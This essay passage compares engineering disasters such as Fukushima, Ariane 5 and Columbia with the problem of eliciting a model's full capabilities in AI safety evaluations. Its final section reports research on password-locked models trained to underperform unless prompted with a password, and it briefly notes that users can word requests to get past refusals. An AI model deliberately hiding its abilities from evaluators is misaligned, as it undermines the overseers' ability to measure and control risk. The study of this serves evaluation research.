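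The location of the Jogan earthquake was uncertain, so asking for more research was reasonable. But that uncertainty was a poor reason to keep relying on an estimate that assumed such an earthquake could not happen again. The risk of waiting also depended on the disputed rate. An event with a return period of 1,000 years has a 0.8% chance of happening in the eight years from 2008 to 2016, compared with 0.008% at the upper end of TEPCO's 2006 estimate.

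TEPCO could have taken some precautions before the research was finished. The National Research Council lists moving or protecting the pumps, raising the generators and batteries, sealing entrances, and keeping spare equipment on higher ground. Its committee found the company's lack of urgency "puzzling", because TEPCO had acted promptly on other hazards. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, TEPCO added an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi and a fire-fighting system that could pump water into the reactors, both of which proved useful in 2011.

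### Why passing the limit was so destructive

The earthquake cut the plant's connection to the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. At Units 2, 3 and 5, the shaking exceeded even the revised design values by 15 to 26% in one direction, but according to the IAEA, it caused no damage serious enough to affect the course of the accident.

The main wave arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake. Water up to 5.5 m deep surrounded Units 1 to 4 and entered the buildings through doors, air intakes, hatches, and openings for pipes and cables. It flooded generators, batteries, and electrical panels on the lower floors, along with the seawater pumps by the shore. The plant lost most of its power and its means of moving heat into the sea almost simultaneously. Reactors continue to produce heat after they shut down, and without cooling, the fuel in Units 1 to 3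 melted.

Buildings designed for earthquakes usually have reserve strength, so a little extra shaking only uses up some of it. Japanese rules also required reactor buildings to withstand several times the sideways force used for ordinary buildings. Ground level offers no such reserve against a flood, because the site stays dry until the water rises above it, and then everything low down gets wet. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect.

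Backup equipment did not help much because the backups were vulnerable to the same flood. If two generators each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is 1 in 10,000. But if a flood would disable both, the chance of losing both is at least as high as the chance of the flood. At Fukushima Daiichi, one generator at Unit 6, which was cooled by air rather than seawater, kept working. It supplied Units 5 and 6, which reached a safe shutdown on 20 March.

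Fukushima Daini shows how much a single surviving power supply could matter. The tsunami there also exceeded TEPCO's estimate, reaching 9.1 m instead of 5.2 m, and disabled most of the pumps and generators. But one line from the grid still worked, so operators could read their instruments. Workers laid nearly 9 km of temporary cable and replaced damaged motors, and all four reactors were in safe shutdown by 15 March.

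### Onagawa's higher ground

The Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was 80 km from the earthquake's epicentre, compared with 150 km for Fukushima Daiichi. Its three reactors shut down safely. The tsunami there reached 13 m according to the National Research Council, or 13.8 m according to the IAEA, but the main buildings stood on ground at 14.8 m.

Onagawa's builders started with a forecast no better than Fukushima's. When they obtained the permit for the first reactor in 1970, a survey of historical literature had put the tsunami level at only 2 to 3 m, but they chose ground about 12 m above that level. The estimate rose to 9.1 m in 1987, using computer simulation, and to 13.6 m in 2002, using the civil engineers' method. The ground was higher than both later estimates, so the plant did not depend on the original estimate being right.

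Onagawa's builders had more reason for caution than TEPCO had at Fukushima. The coast at Onagawa has narrow, V-shaped inlets that amplify tsunamis, and the record for the region included much larger waves. The same civil engineers' method that underestimated the hazard at Fukushima gave a fairly accurate tsunami level for Onagawa, because its list of earthquakes included the ones that mattered most there.

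Onagawa's margin in 2011 was also smaller than the heights suggest, because the earthquake lowered the land there by more than a metre. That left less than a metre between the water and the ground of the main site. Seawater still entered the basement of one reactor building and disabled two emergency generators. Three others kept running, and one of the plant's five outside power lines survived. The plant was protected by a combination of high ground, raised pump motors and a working power line.

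### Was the flood foreseeable?

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made, and that those responsible could and should have foreseen and prevented it. The commission also suspected that the earthquake itself had damaged essential equipment at Unit 1. The IAEA disagreed about the earthquake damage, because later data showed that the generators failed immediately after the seawater pumps, suggesting that the tsunami was the cause.

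The IAEA reached a similar view of the tsunami estimates, though it expressly avoided questions of legal responsibility. If assessors had followed the cautious international practice of the time, or used evidence from similar faults abroad, they would have obtained a tsunami close to TEPCO's 2008 trial result. They could even have assumed a magnitude above 9 for the Japan Trench. After the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, scientists argued in two papers, published in 2007 and 2008, that magnitude 9 earthquakes could happen wherever one plate slides beneath another. But the seismologists advising the Japanese government did not expect one at the Japan Trench, and the government's 2005 hazard map gave a maximum magnitude of about 8 off Miyagi and Fukushima.

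Japanese courts have disagreed about what TEPCO's executives should have done. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The judge found that they had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami (Fortune, 2022).

The Tokyo High Court overturned that award on 6 June 2025. It held that the executives could not be found to have had the necessary foresight before the earthquake (Taipei Times, 2025). The court did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" that required immediate action (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The shareholders' lawyer called the ruling contradictory and announced an appeal to the Supreme Court. Three months earlier, two former executives' acquittals on criminal negligence charges had become final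 (TerraDaily, *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses*, 2025).

The government's 2002 assessment concerned the earthquake, and TEPCO calculated the height of the tsunami six years later. Some news reports make the government's warning sound more specific than it was. For example, JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) says that the 2002 assessment predicted a tsunami of up to 15.6 m. The executives' case depended on whether TEPCO's calculation was reliable enough to oblige them to act.

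Claims against the state raised a different question, whether stricter regulation would have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable, and later courts have followed it. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court rejected evacuees' claims against the state because it found that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 2026). It ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about 90 million yen in total. In August, 176 other evacuees settled with TEPCO and dropped their claims against the state (nuclear-news, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026). On 28 October the Tokyo District Court awarded 63 million yen to 212 residents (Edaily, *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상"*, 2026). These awards do not establish whether anyone could have foreseen the flood, because Japanese law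 makes a nuclear operator liable for damage without proof of fault.

The trial calculation partly supports the Osaka court's reasoning. The real tsunami was almost 4 m higher in front of Units 1 to 4 than the calculation had predicted, so a sea wall designed for the predicted wave might have failed. The National Research Council also doubted that extra precautions would have fully protected the plant, but it thought they might have reduced the flooding damage and given operators more time to restore power. Sealed buildings or spare generators on higher ground would have depended less than a wall on predicting the wave's exact height.

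TEPCO's claim that water would not reach the reactors rested on 400 years without a great earthquake off Fukushima, and the High Court's decision about the executives does not make that claim any stronger. The decision was about personal liability, for which a court can reasonably require a clear and urgent warning.

### What international guidance asks for

Before 2011, the IAEA already required assessors to use prehistoric as well as historical evidence of tsunamis, and to consider how the shape of the coast could amplify the waves. The agency's 2012 guide to flood hazards kept these principles and added more detailed advice, drawing mainly on the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. An annex to the guide describes the Japanese civil engineers' method as an example of national practice, but the annex is not part of the standard.

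A few centuries of local records are not enough to assess a tsunami with a return period of about 10,000 years, so assessors should add geological traces of past tsunamis and evidence from similar faults elsewhere in the world. They should also allow for uncertainty and check whether a slightly higher flood would cause a sudden loss of safety functions.

The guidance prefers a "dry site", where everything important to safety stands above the design flood, after allowing for tides, storm surges and any sinking of the land. If a plant relies on a sea wall instead, the operator must design, inspect and maintain the wall as safety equipment. Either kind of protection can fail suddenly once water passes it, so the plant also needs waterproofing and other backup measures that keep the reactors shut down and cool.

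Drawing on the accident, the IAEA also recommends reassessing hazards regularly throughout a plant's life, with independent reviewers from other organisations or countries. When a new estimate is higher than the old one, the operator and regulator should promptly add interim protection, even if experts still disagree about which estimate is right.

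## What the three cases share and how far they generalise

De Havilland, NASA and TEPCO each relied on evidence with a gap that somebody close to the decision already knew about.

| Case | Evidence relied on | Condition it missed | Known beforehand | Reason for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1953 | A test cabin that lasted 18,000 pressurisations | Cabins that had never been overloaded | The chief structural engineer knew that overloads might lengthen the test cabin's life | The cabin had lasted over 20 times as many flights as any Comet had made |
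| Challenger, 1986 | 24 flights without losing a shuttle | Joints at about 30°F | Thiokol's engineers warned that cold would slow the seals | Damaged rings had still sealed, and the data on cold were inconclusive |
| Fukushima, 2008 | About 400 years of records | A great earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | TEPCO's engineers had calculated water up to 15.7 m on ground at 10 m | The record held no such earthquake, and experts needed to study the question |

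The open question was whether the gap mattered. In the Comet case, Harper considered the overloads himself and the Court recorded no challenge from a colleague, so "dispute" is too strong a word.

Each reason in the last column relied on the evidence that was in doubt. Harper's margin came from the overloaded cabin, Thiokol's from warmer flights, and TEPCO's reassurance from the short record itself. A wide margin does little to establish safety if the gap in the evidence could have produced it.

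The organisations handled the gap differently. Harper trusted his margin, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers within half an hour, and TEPCO sent the question out for years of study. To TEPCO's specialists, the deferral felt much like being overruled. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* uses testimony from later trials to show that they had accepted the government's earthquake assessment by 2008 and begun planning a breakwater and a sea wall. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy chief nuclear officer, decided to keep the old design level until the study was finished. One of the specialists expected the study to confirm that the plant needed protection, and a group manager regarded the decision as "buying time". Another manager, who told prosecutors that protecting the plant against a 15.7 m tsunami had seemed unrealistic, was objecting to the remedy rather than the calculation.

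### Ariane 5: software from an earlier rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software carried over from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

1. Two identical units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's position and movement. Both ran the same software.
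2. One routine in that software aligned the units before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had no need of this, but engineers kept the routine so that the two rockets' software would match.
3. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can hold nothing above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large.
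4. The conversion failed and the standby unit shut itself down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
5. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that had not occurred, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

Engineers had examined this conversion years before and found seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that those three either had physical limits or a large margin of safety. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked whether it was still true on the path Ariane 5 would fly. The project's partners had agreed to leave that path out of the units' specification.

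The units passed environmental tests harsher than Ariane 5 required. But nobody fed them the signals of a simulated Ariane 5 flight, a feasible test that would have exposed the fault. Engineers did simulate complete flights, but used software models in place of the real units. They had planned to include the units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered them already qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments for leaving the units out, but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had proved that the equipment would work on a new rocket.

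Ariane 5 is a clear case of tests that did not cover the operating conditions. Another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would have added no evidence that the software was safe on Ariane 5's trajectory, and the standby unit did not help because it ran the same software. The case fits the rest of the pattern only in part. Engineers knew that they had left the variable unprotected and the trajectory out of the specification, but the inquiry found that the reviewers had not realised the tests were inadequate. No one argued over whether the gap mattered, apparently because no one had connected the unprotected variable with the missing trajectory.

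### Columbia: a damage model built on small debris

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 81 seconds after its launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Cameras recorded the strike but not the damage. Over the following weekend, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes, engineers at Boeing, a shuttle contractor, estimated the damage with a formula called Crater:

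*p* = 0.0195 (*L*/*d*)^0.45 · *d* · *ρ*ₚ^0.27 · (*V* − *V**)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) · *ρ*ₜ^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth to which debris penetrates one of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. *L*, *d* and *ρ*ₚ are the debris's length, diameter and density, and *V* is the part of its velocity directed into the tile. *V** is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *ρ*ₜ are the tile's strength and density. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. Engineers had confirmed the formula only for small pieces.

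| Property of the debris | Range checked | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |

The foam's speed and density were within the tested range, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest piece tested. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because engineers did not believe any could hit the shuttle.

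Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because the formula left out a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile and because, in tests, it had predicted more damage than the debris caused. But those tests had used small pieces, and nobody knew whether Crater would also overestimate the damage from a large one.

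The fatal damage was to the leading edge of the wing, not the tiles, according to the Board's findings as listed by Spaceflight Now. For the carbon panels there, the team used a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with pieces of ice less than an inch across. It indicated that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's possible flight paths, the foam hit the panels at 21 degrees. The analysts still judged that the panels would hold, because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uneasy about this extrapolation, but the team did no other analysis of the panels.

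Columbia fits the pattern better than Ariane 5 does. The engineer who ran Crater had reservations about using it on such a large piece of foam. The team wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, which would have replaced the extrapolation with an observation, but managers declined to obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage. However, the team did not grasp the full extent of the problem with Crater, and the team's uncertainties never fully reached the managers.

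Crater's result was also a warning, and the reassurance came from the flight record. After an earlier foam loss in October 2002, the case for continuing to fly included the claim that no such loss had endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. Most of those flights gave engineers little evidence about large pieces of foam. Only six earlier flights are known to have lost foam from the part of the tank that shed it on Columbia. By the formula for failure-free trials, six losses without a disaster are compatible with a 39% chance of disaster each time. Even six overstates the evidence, because the piece lost in October hit the attachment ring of a booster, not the shuttle's wing.

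### Did managers misjudge the warnings or discount them?

NASA's two accidents have produced the fullest arguments about why people carry on despite a known gap. Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who described the normalisation of deviance, worked through some 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 official interviews. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she first assumed managers had broken rules to meet a schedule, but concluded that the Challenger launch was a "mistake, not misconduct". After each flight with seal damage, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analysed it and classified it as an acceptable risk. The next successful flight turned that decision into a precedent.

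Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, gives three causes:

- The engineers and managers responsible for the boosters built up a shared belief that the damage was acceptable. It came in small steps, and most flights had none.
- Cost, schedule and attention to procedure were part of normal engineering work at NASA, so flying on while studying the problem looked like proper conduct.
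- Reviewers outside the group depended on what the group told them. By the time a risk assessment reached the top level of review, day-long arguments had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes.

On this account, a waiver was a signed document recording an extra review, not a way of ignoring a rule. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had also prepared the analyses that justified earlier flights.

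The rival explanation puts more weight on the schedule. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that engineers had recognised the seal problem early enough to redesign the joint, but that NASA and Thiokol had put flight schedules and costs ahead of safety. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, and the committee partly blamed itself and Congress for that goal. The committee also found that the first reaction of Marshall's managers on the eve of the launch caused Thiokol's management to discount proper technical concerns.

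Vaughan's account and that of the House Committee on Science and Technology are closer than they first appear. Vaughan agrees that schedule pressure was critical, but argues that it shaped what both engineers and managers thought was reasonable. The committee called the fundamental problem poor technical decision-making, not a deliberate gamble. The two accounts disagree more directly about whether rules were broken. Vaughan found no violations, whereas the committee thought the head of Marshall's shuttle projects might have broken policy by not reporting the teleconference to his superiors.

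Vaughan's explanation is the stronger one for the years before the accident, because the same engineers had agreed to flight after flight. It is less convincing for the last evening, when Thiokol's engineers plainly recommended that NASA not launch. Boisjoly, who read a draft of the book, objected, "You make us sound like puppets." He had worked in the same culture as the managers and reached the opposite conclusion, so the culture did not determine the decision. Schedule pressure does not fully explain it either, since Vaughan notes that the same engineers had previously won a two-month delay to another launch.

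Columbia supports both sides. NASA's original specification did not allow the tank to shed foam, but managers gradually came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, which is the drift Vaughan describes. Yet Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, called the argument for flying after October's foam loss "lousy" in an email she sent while Columbia was in orbit. She could see that the argument was weak, so she had not simply absorbed it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that her attention had moved to whether the next launch could go ahead on time. The eighth chapter of the Board's report also endorses Vaughan's thesis, but this is not independent support because Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes.

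Neither explanation transfers easily to the Comet, where an engineer made one judgement about one test, with no series of accepted failures behind it.

### What a collection of disasters leaves out

Once people know the outcome, the warning that proved right stands out from the others. Vaughan found that this had affected the Challenger inquiry. Of the fifteen working engineers in the teleconference, the Presidential Commission called to testify the seven who had opposed the launch and none who had favoured it. The Commission also reported that a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, had called the joint design unacceptable in a 1977 memo. But Ray had written that making no change to the design was unacceptable, and he later helped to change it. In 1985 Boisjoly had warned in writing of a "catastrophe", but at NASA this was an official category of failure that covered more than 700 other shuttle parts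 as well as the boosters.

The "Known beforehand" column in the table above is open to the same objection, since it picks one concern out of the many that each organisation was dealing with. Harper's entry is the least secure because it rests on what he told the Court after the accidents. Thiokol's charts and TEPCO's calculation date from before the disasters, so they are not products of hindsight, but they may look more decisive now than they did then. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board reproduced the rocket's failure in simulations afterwards, but acknowledged that such design errors are hard to find in advance.

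A second objection is that every case here was included because something went wrong. When an extrapolation turns out to be sound, there is no accident to investigate. Suppose that engineers approved 1,000 systems despite a known gap in the evidence, and three of them failed, a failure rate of 0.3%. If they had approved only six, the rate would be 50%. The three accident reports could be identical either way. Studying only the disasters leaves out the successes needed to estimate the risk, which is the same mistake as plotting only the shuttle flights with damaged seals.

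A few of the missing cases appear in the inquiries. Ariane 5's reviewers had successfully dealt with thousands of potential failures, and leaving the velocity variable unprotected never harmed an Ariane 4. The method that underestimated the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi gave a good estimate for Onagawa. The Columbia investigators found another gap in the testing of the shuttle's bolt catchers, which hold fragments of the bolts that release the boosters. According to Spaceflight Now, NASA had certified them by extrapolating from similar parts, without testing the ones that flew. The Board blamed foam for the accident, so this gap might have gone unnoticed without the foam strike.

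Even the known failures can be a skewed sample. Five of the seven recorded foam losses from the same part of the tank were on Columbia's flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board at first considered faulting NASA for missing a trend. It then noticed that Columbia had made a quarter of all shuttle flights but more than a third of those with usable pictures of that part. The cluster probably arose because foam losses on Columbia's flights were more likely to be photographed.

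The cases therefore show how such tests can fail, but not how often they do. One well-documented example is enough to show that a long, honest and successful test does not always rule out a hazard. Estimating the frequency would require starting from approvals instead of accidents, listing the known gaps in a large number of them before anyone knew the outcomes, and then following them all.

Without that figure, the cases cannot justify halting a project whenever somebody finds a difference between test and use, but they do justify asking for evidence that the difference does not affect. For the Comet, that meant a test of a cabin that had not been overloaded; for Ariane 5, a simulated flight with the real guidance units; and for Columbia, a photograph of the wing.

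## Elicitation: what a model's failure on a dangerous task shows

Ruling out a hazard from an AI model requires an upper bound on what anyone could do with it. As Barnett and Thiergart argued, evaluations give only a lower bound, because a model that fails with one set of instructions, tools and time may succeed with another. NASA could state in degrees how much colder Challenger's launch was than any earlier one, but a developer has no comparable scale for how hard its evaluators tried to get the model to succeed.

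Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance evaluators got from the model and what a more capable or persistent user could get.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the skill. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found. It also leaves out skills that a user could add with tools or further training, which also count when judging a hazard.

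### What evaluators can change

| Means | What evaluators change | How a failure can become a success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text the model receives | Worked examples, or a request to reason step by step, bring out a better method |
| Tools and agent software | What the model can look up and act on | The model runs its code, reads the error and corrects it |
| Repeated attempts | The number of tries | Answers vary by chance, and one of them may be right |
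| Longer running time | How much the model can read and write before it must stop | The model explores more approaches and recovers from mistakes |
| Fine-tuning | The model itself, through further training | A skill the model rarely shows becomes its usual response |
| A version trained not to refuse | The model's willingness | The model attempts tasks that the public version declines |

A language model on its own only produces text. Agent software carries out the commands in that text, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step. Evaluators often combine several of these methods. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also has copies of a model criticise or debate one another's work, according to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

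Refusals can be mistaken for inability. Developers train public models to decline dangerous requests, so an evaluator who counts a refusal as a failure is measuring willingness rather than ability. A user who finds wording that gets past the refusal can use whatever ability the model has. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by testing a version of the model that does not refuse.

### A task solved once in a hundred attempts

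Suppose a model solves a task in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.99^10, or 90%. But a user who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^500).

| Attempts | Chance that all fail | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99% |

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the formula for failure-free trials gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on its success rate, which rules out very little. If it fails all 300 attempts, the bound falls to 1%, but the true rate could still be high enough that a user with 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

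To be 95% confident that a user who makes 500 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, an evaluator must show that the success rate per attempt is below about 1 in 10,000. That takes about 29,000 attempts without a success, or 58 times as many as the user makes. The ratio is roughly the same for any large number of user attempts, so evaluators can't reach this confidence about persistent users through repetition alone.

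The example assumes that the user can recognise a success. A hacker usually knows when an attack has worked, but someone with 500 different recipes for a chemical has no easy way to tell which one is right. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, cites evidence on both situations in a review of ways to measure ability. AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, went from solving almost no problems at the first attempt to more than 15% with 1,000 attempts and more than 30% with a million. But where no automatic check exists, the results of common methods for picking the best answer stop improving after several hundred samples.

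A 1% average success rate could mean that the model has a 1% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in 100 and never solves the other 99. In the second case, repeating the failed tasks achieves nothing. To distinguish the two, evaluators have to run each task many times and report the results for each task separately.

How evaluators count attempts can greatly change a published result. Google DeepMind first reported a single-attempt score of about 0.15 on its test of a model's ability to do AI research. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

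### How large the measured gaps have been

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare different means of elicitation. Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into the extra training that would have produced it. If *C* is the computing power used to train a model, and *C*′ is what an unassisted model would have needed to match the improved score, the gain is *C*′/*C*. For example, they estimated that teaching a model to use a web browser improved its answers to factual questions as much as increasing the computing power used to train it more than 13-fold.

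Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a 20-fold increase. On one set of language tests, showing the model a few solved examples, with no further training, was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase. When a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applied to particular tasks, so the 13-fold gain from a browser did not extend to everything the model did. But they showed that someone with little money could raise a released model's performance well above its tested level.

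The best-known gap in a test of dangerous abilities is in CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that Meta published in 2024. Meta made little effort to draw out the models' best performance. Security researchers at Google then repeated some of the tests in a project called Naptime, which let the model reason at length and use tools such as a debugger. On one set of tests, the top score rose from 5% to 100%. These were small exercises, and a perfect score did not mean a model was a dangerous hacker. Meta may have been right that models of the time posed little danger, but the low scores it reported were poor evidence of this.

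Two organisations can also get very different scores from the same model. In 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for its model Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tasks in RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The difference between the two organisations' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. The scores alone do not show which part of METR's set-up was responsible, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's figures would have greatly underestimated both models.

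### Whether scores level off before the test stops

Researchers have recently focused on how long a model runs, which they measure in tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes. Evaluators set a token budget to control costs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a score still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

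McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured where scores stop rising as the token budget grows. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. Each model made ten runs at every task, and in five of them it received feedback on whether each answer was right. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and when its working memory filled up, it replaced earlier material with a summary.

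| Benchmark | Usual budget and largest tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) | Levelled off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Older models sooner than newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | Five of six models, when not told if they were right |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | None of the six models |
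| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | All six models |

The fourth column divides the average gain by the budget increase on a logarithmic scale, which gives the gain per tenfold increase. By this measure, the models improved almost as fast on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath. The average gain on TerminalBench was only 1.3 points, but the budget rose by little more than a third, so the small gain does not show a plateau. Gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

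On hacking tasks, most models were still improving when they reached the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues used earlier AISI runs of 71 short hacking tasks, in which all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest model at a low score and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one. An earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found no plateau on this network or an industrial one. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

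The larger token budgets are affordable. AISI and the security company Irregular found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate on hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. At that price, a task that a model solves in 1% of runs costs about $1,000 per success.

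AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling of tokens. If the trend continued, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. Each additional dollar would buy a smaller improvement, but a rich or determined user could still pay for it.

Newer models also benefit more from large token budgets. Until late 2025, many models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors, so extra tokens were mostly wasted. The newer models that AISI and Irregular tested could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. A budget large enough to find one model's limit may therefore be too small for its successor.

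A low token budget can still be useful for comparing models. In May 2026, the newest models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of short hacking tests with only 2.5 million tokens. With a higher limit, AISI could not have calculated how long a task these models could handle, because they hardly ever failed. A low budget spreads out the scores, but it also means they can't be used as upper bounds on what the models can do.

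AISI's later estimates depended heavily on the token budget. It estimated the longest hacking task that the best models would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure probably involves some extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours.

Outside hacking, some evaluators now allow far more running time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, worked with METR to build MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models have to recreate whole programs without seeing the original code. Its leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, and Epoch AI reports that no model has fully solved it. By comparison, software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, according to The Decoder. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much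 Higher*, joelbkr notes that AI agents spend a few dollars at most on a set of machine-learning tasks that would each take a person a few hours, while hiring that person would cost hundreds of dollars.

There is also evidence that extra running time helps only up to a point. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that scores eventually plateau for models from every release period it covers, and that models with more training score higher at any running budget. If scores also plateau on dangerous tasks, evaluators could in principle keep raising the budget until the score stops changing. METR points out that this method gives no answer when scores never plateau.

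A flat curve can also come from the set-up. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limiting the number of steps, or handling the model's working memory poorly, can produce a false plateau. On HealthBench, larger token budgets made almost no difference to scores, yet the best of a model's repeated answers scored well above its first. The models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user would need a way to tell which answer to keep.

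Scoring can also hide rare successes. In one analysis, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of its runs solved it, to exclude lucky results. That is sensible when comparing generations of models. But with five runs, a task that a model solves 1% of the time would meet this threshold in only about one in 1,000 evaluations, although a user who ran the model 500 times would almost certainly get a solution.

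### Hiding a skill to see whether evaluators can find it

Evaluators normally cannot tell how much ability they have missed. Researchers can measure this by hiding a known skill in a model and checking how much of it each elicitation method recovers. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

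On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. But training on subjects outside the locked set was not very effective.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge and hacking, because those tests used examples from an earlier Claude.

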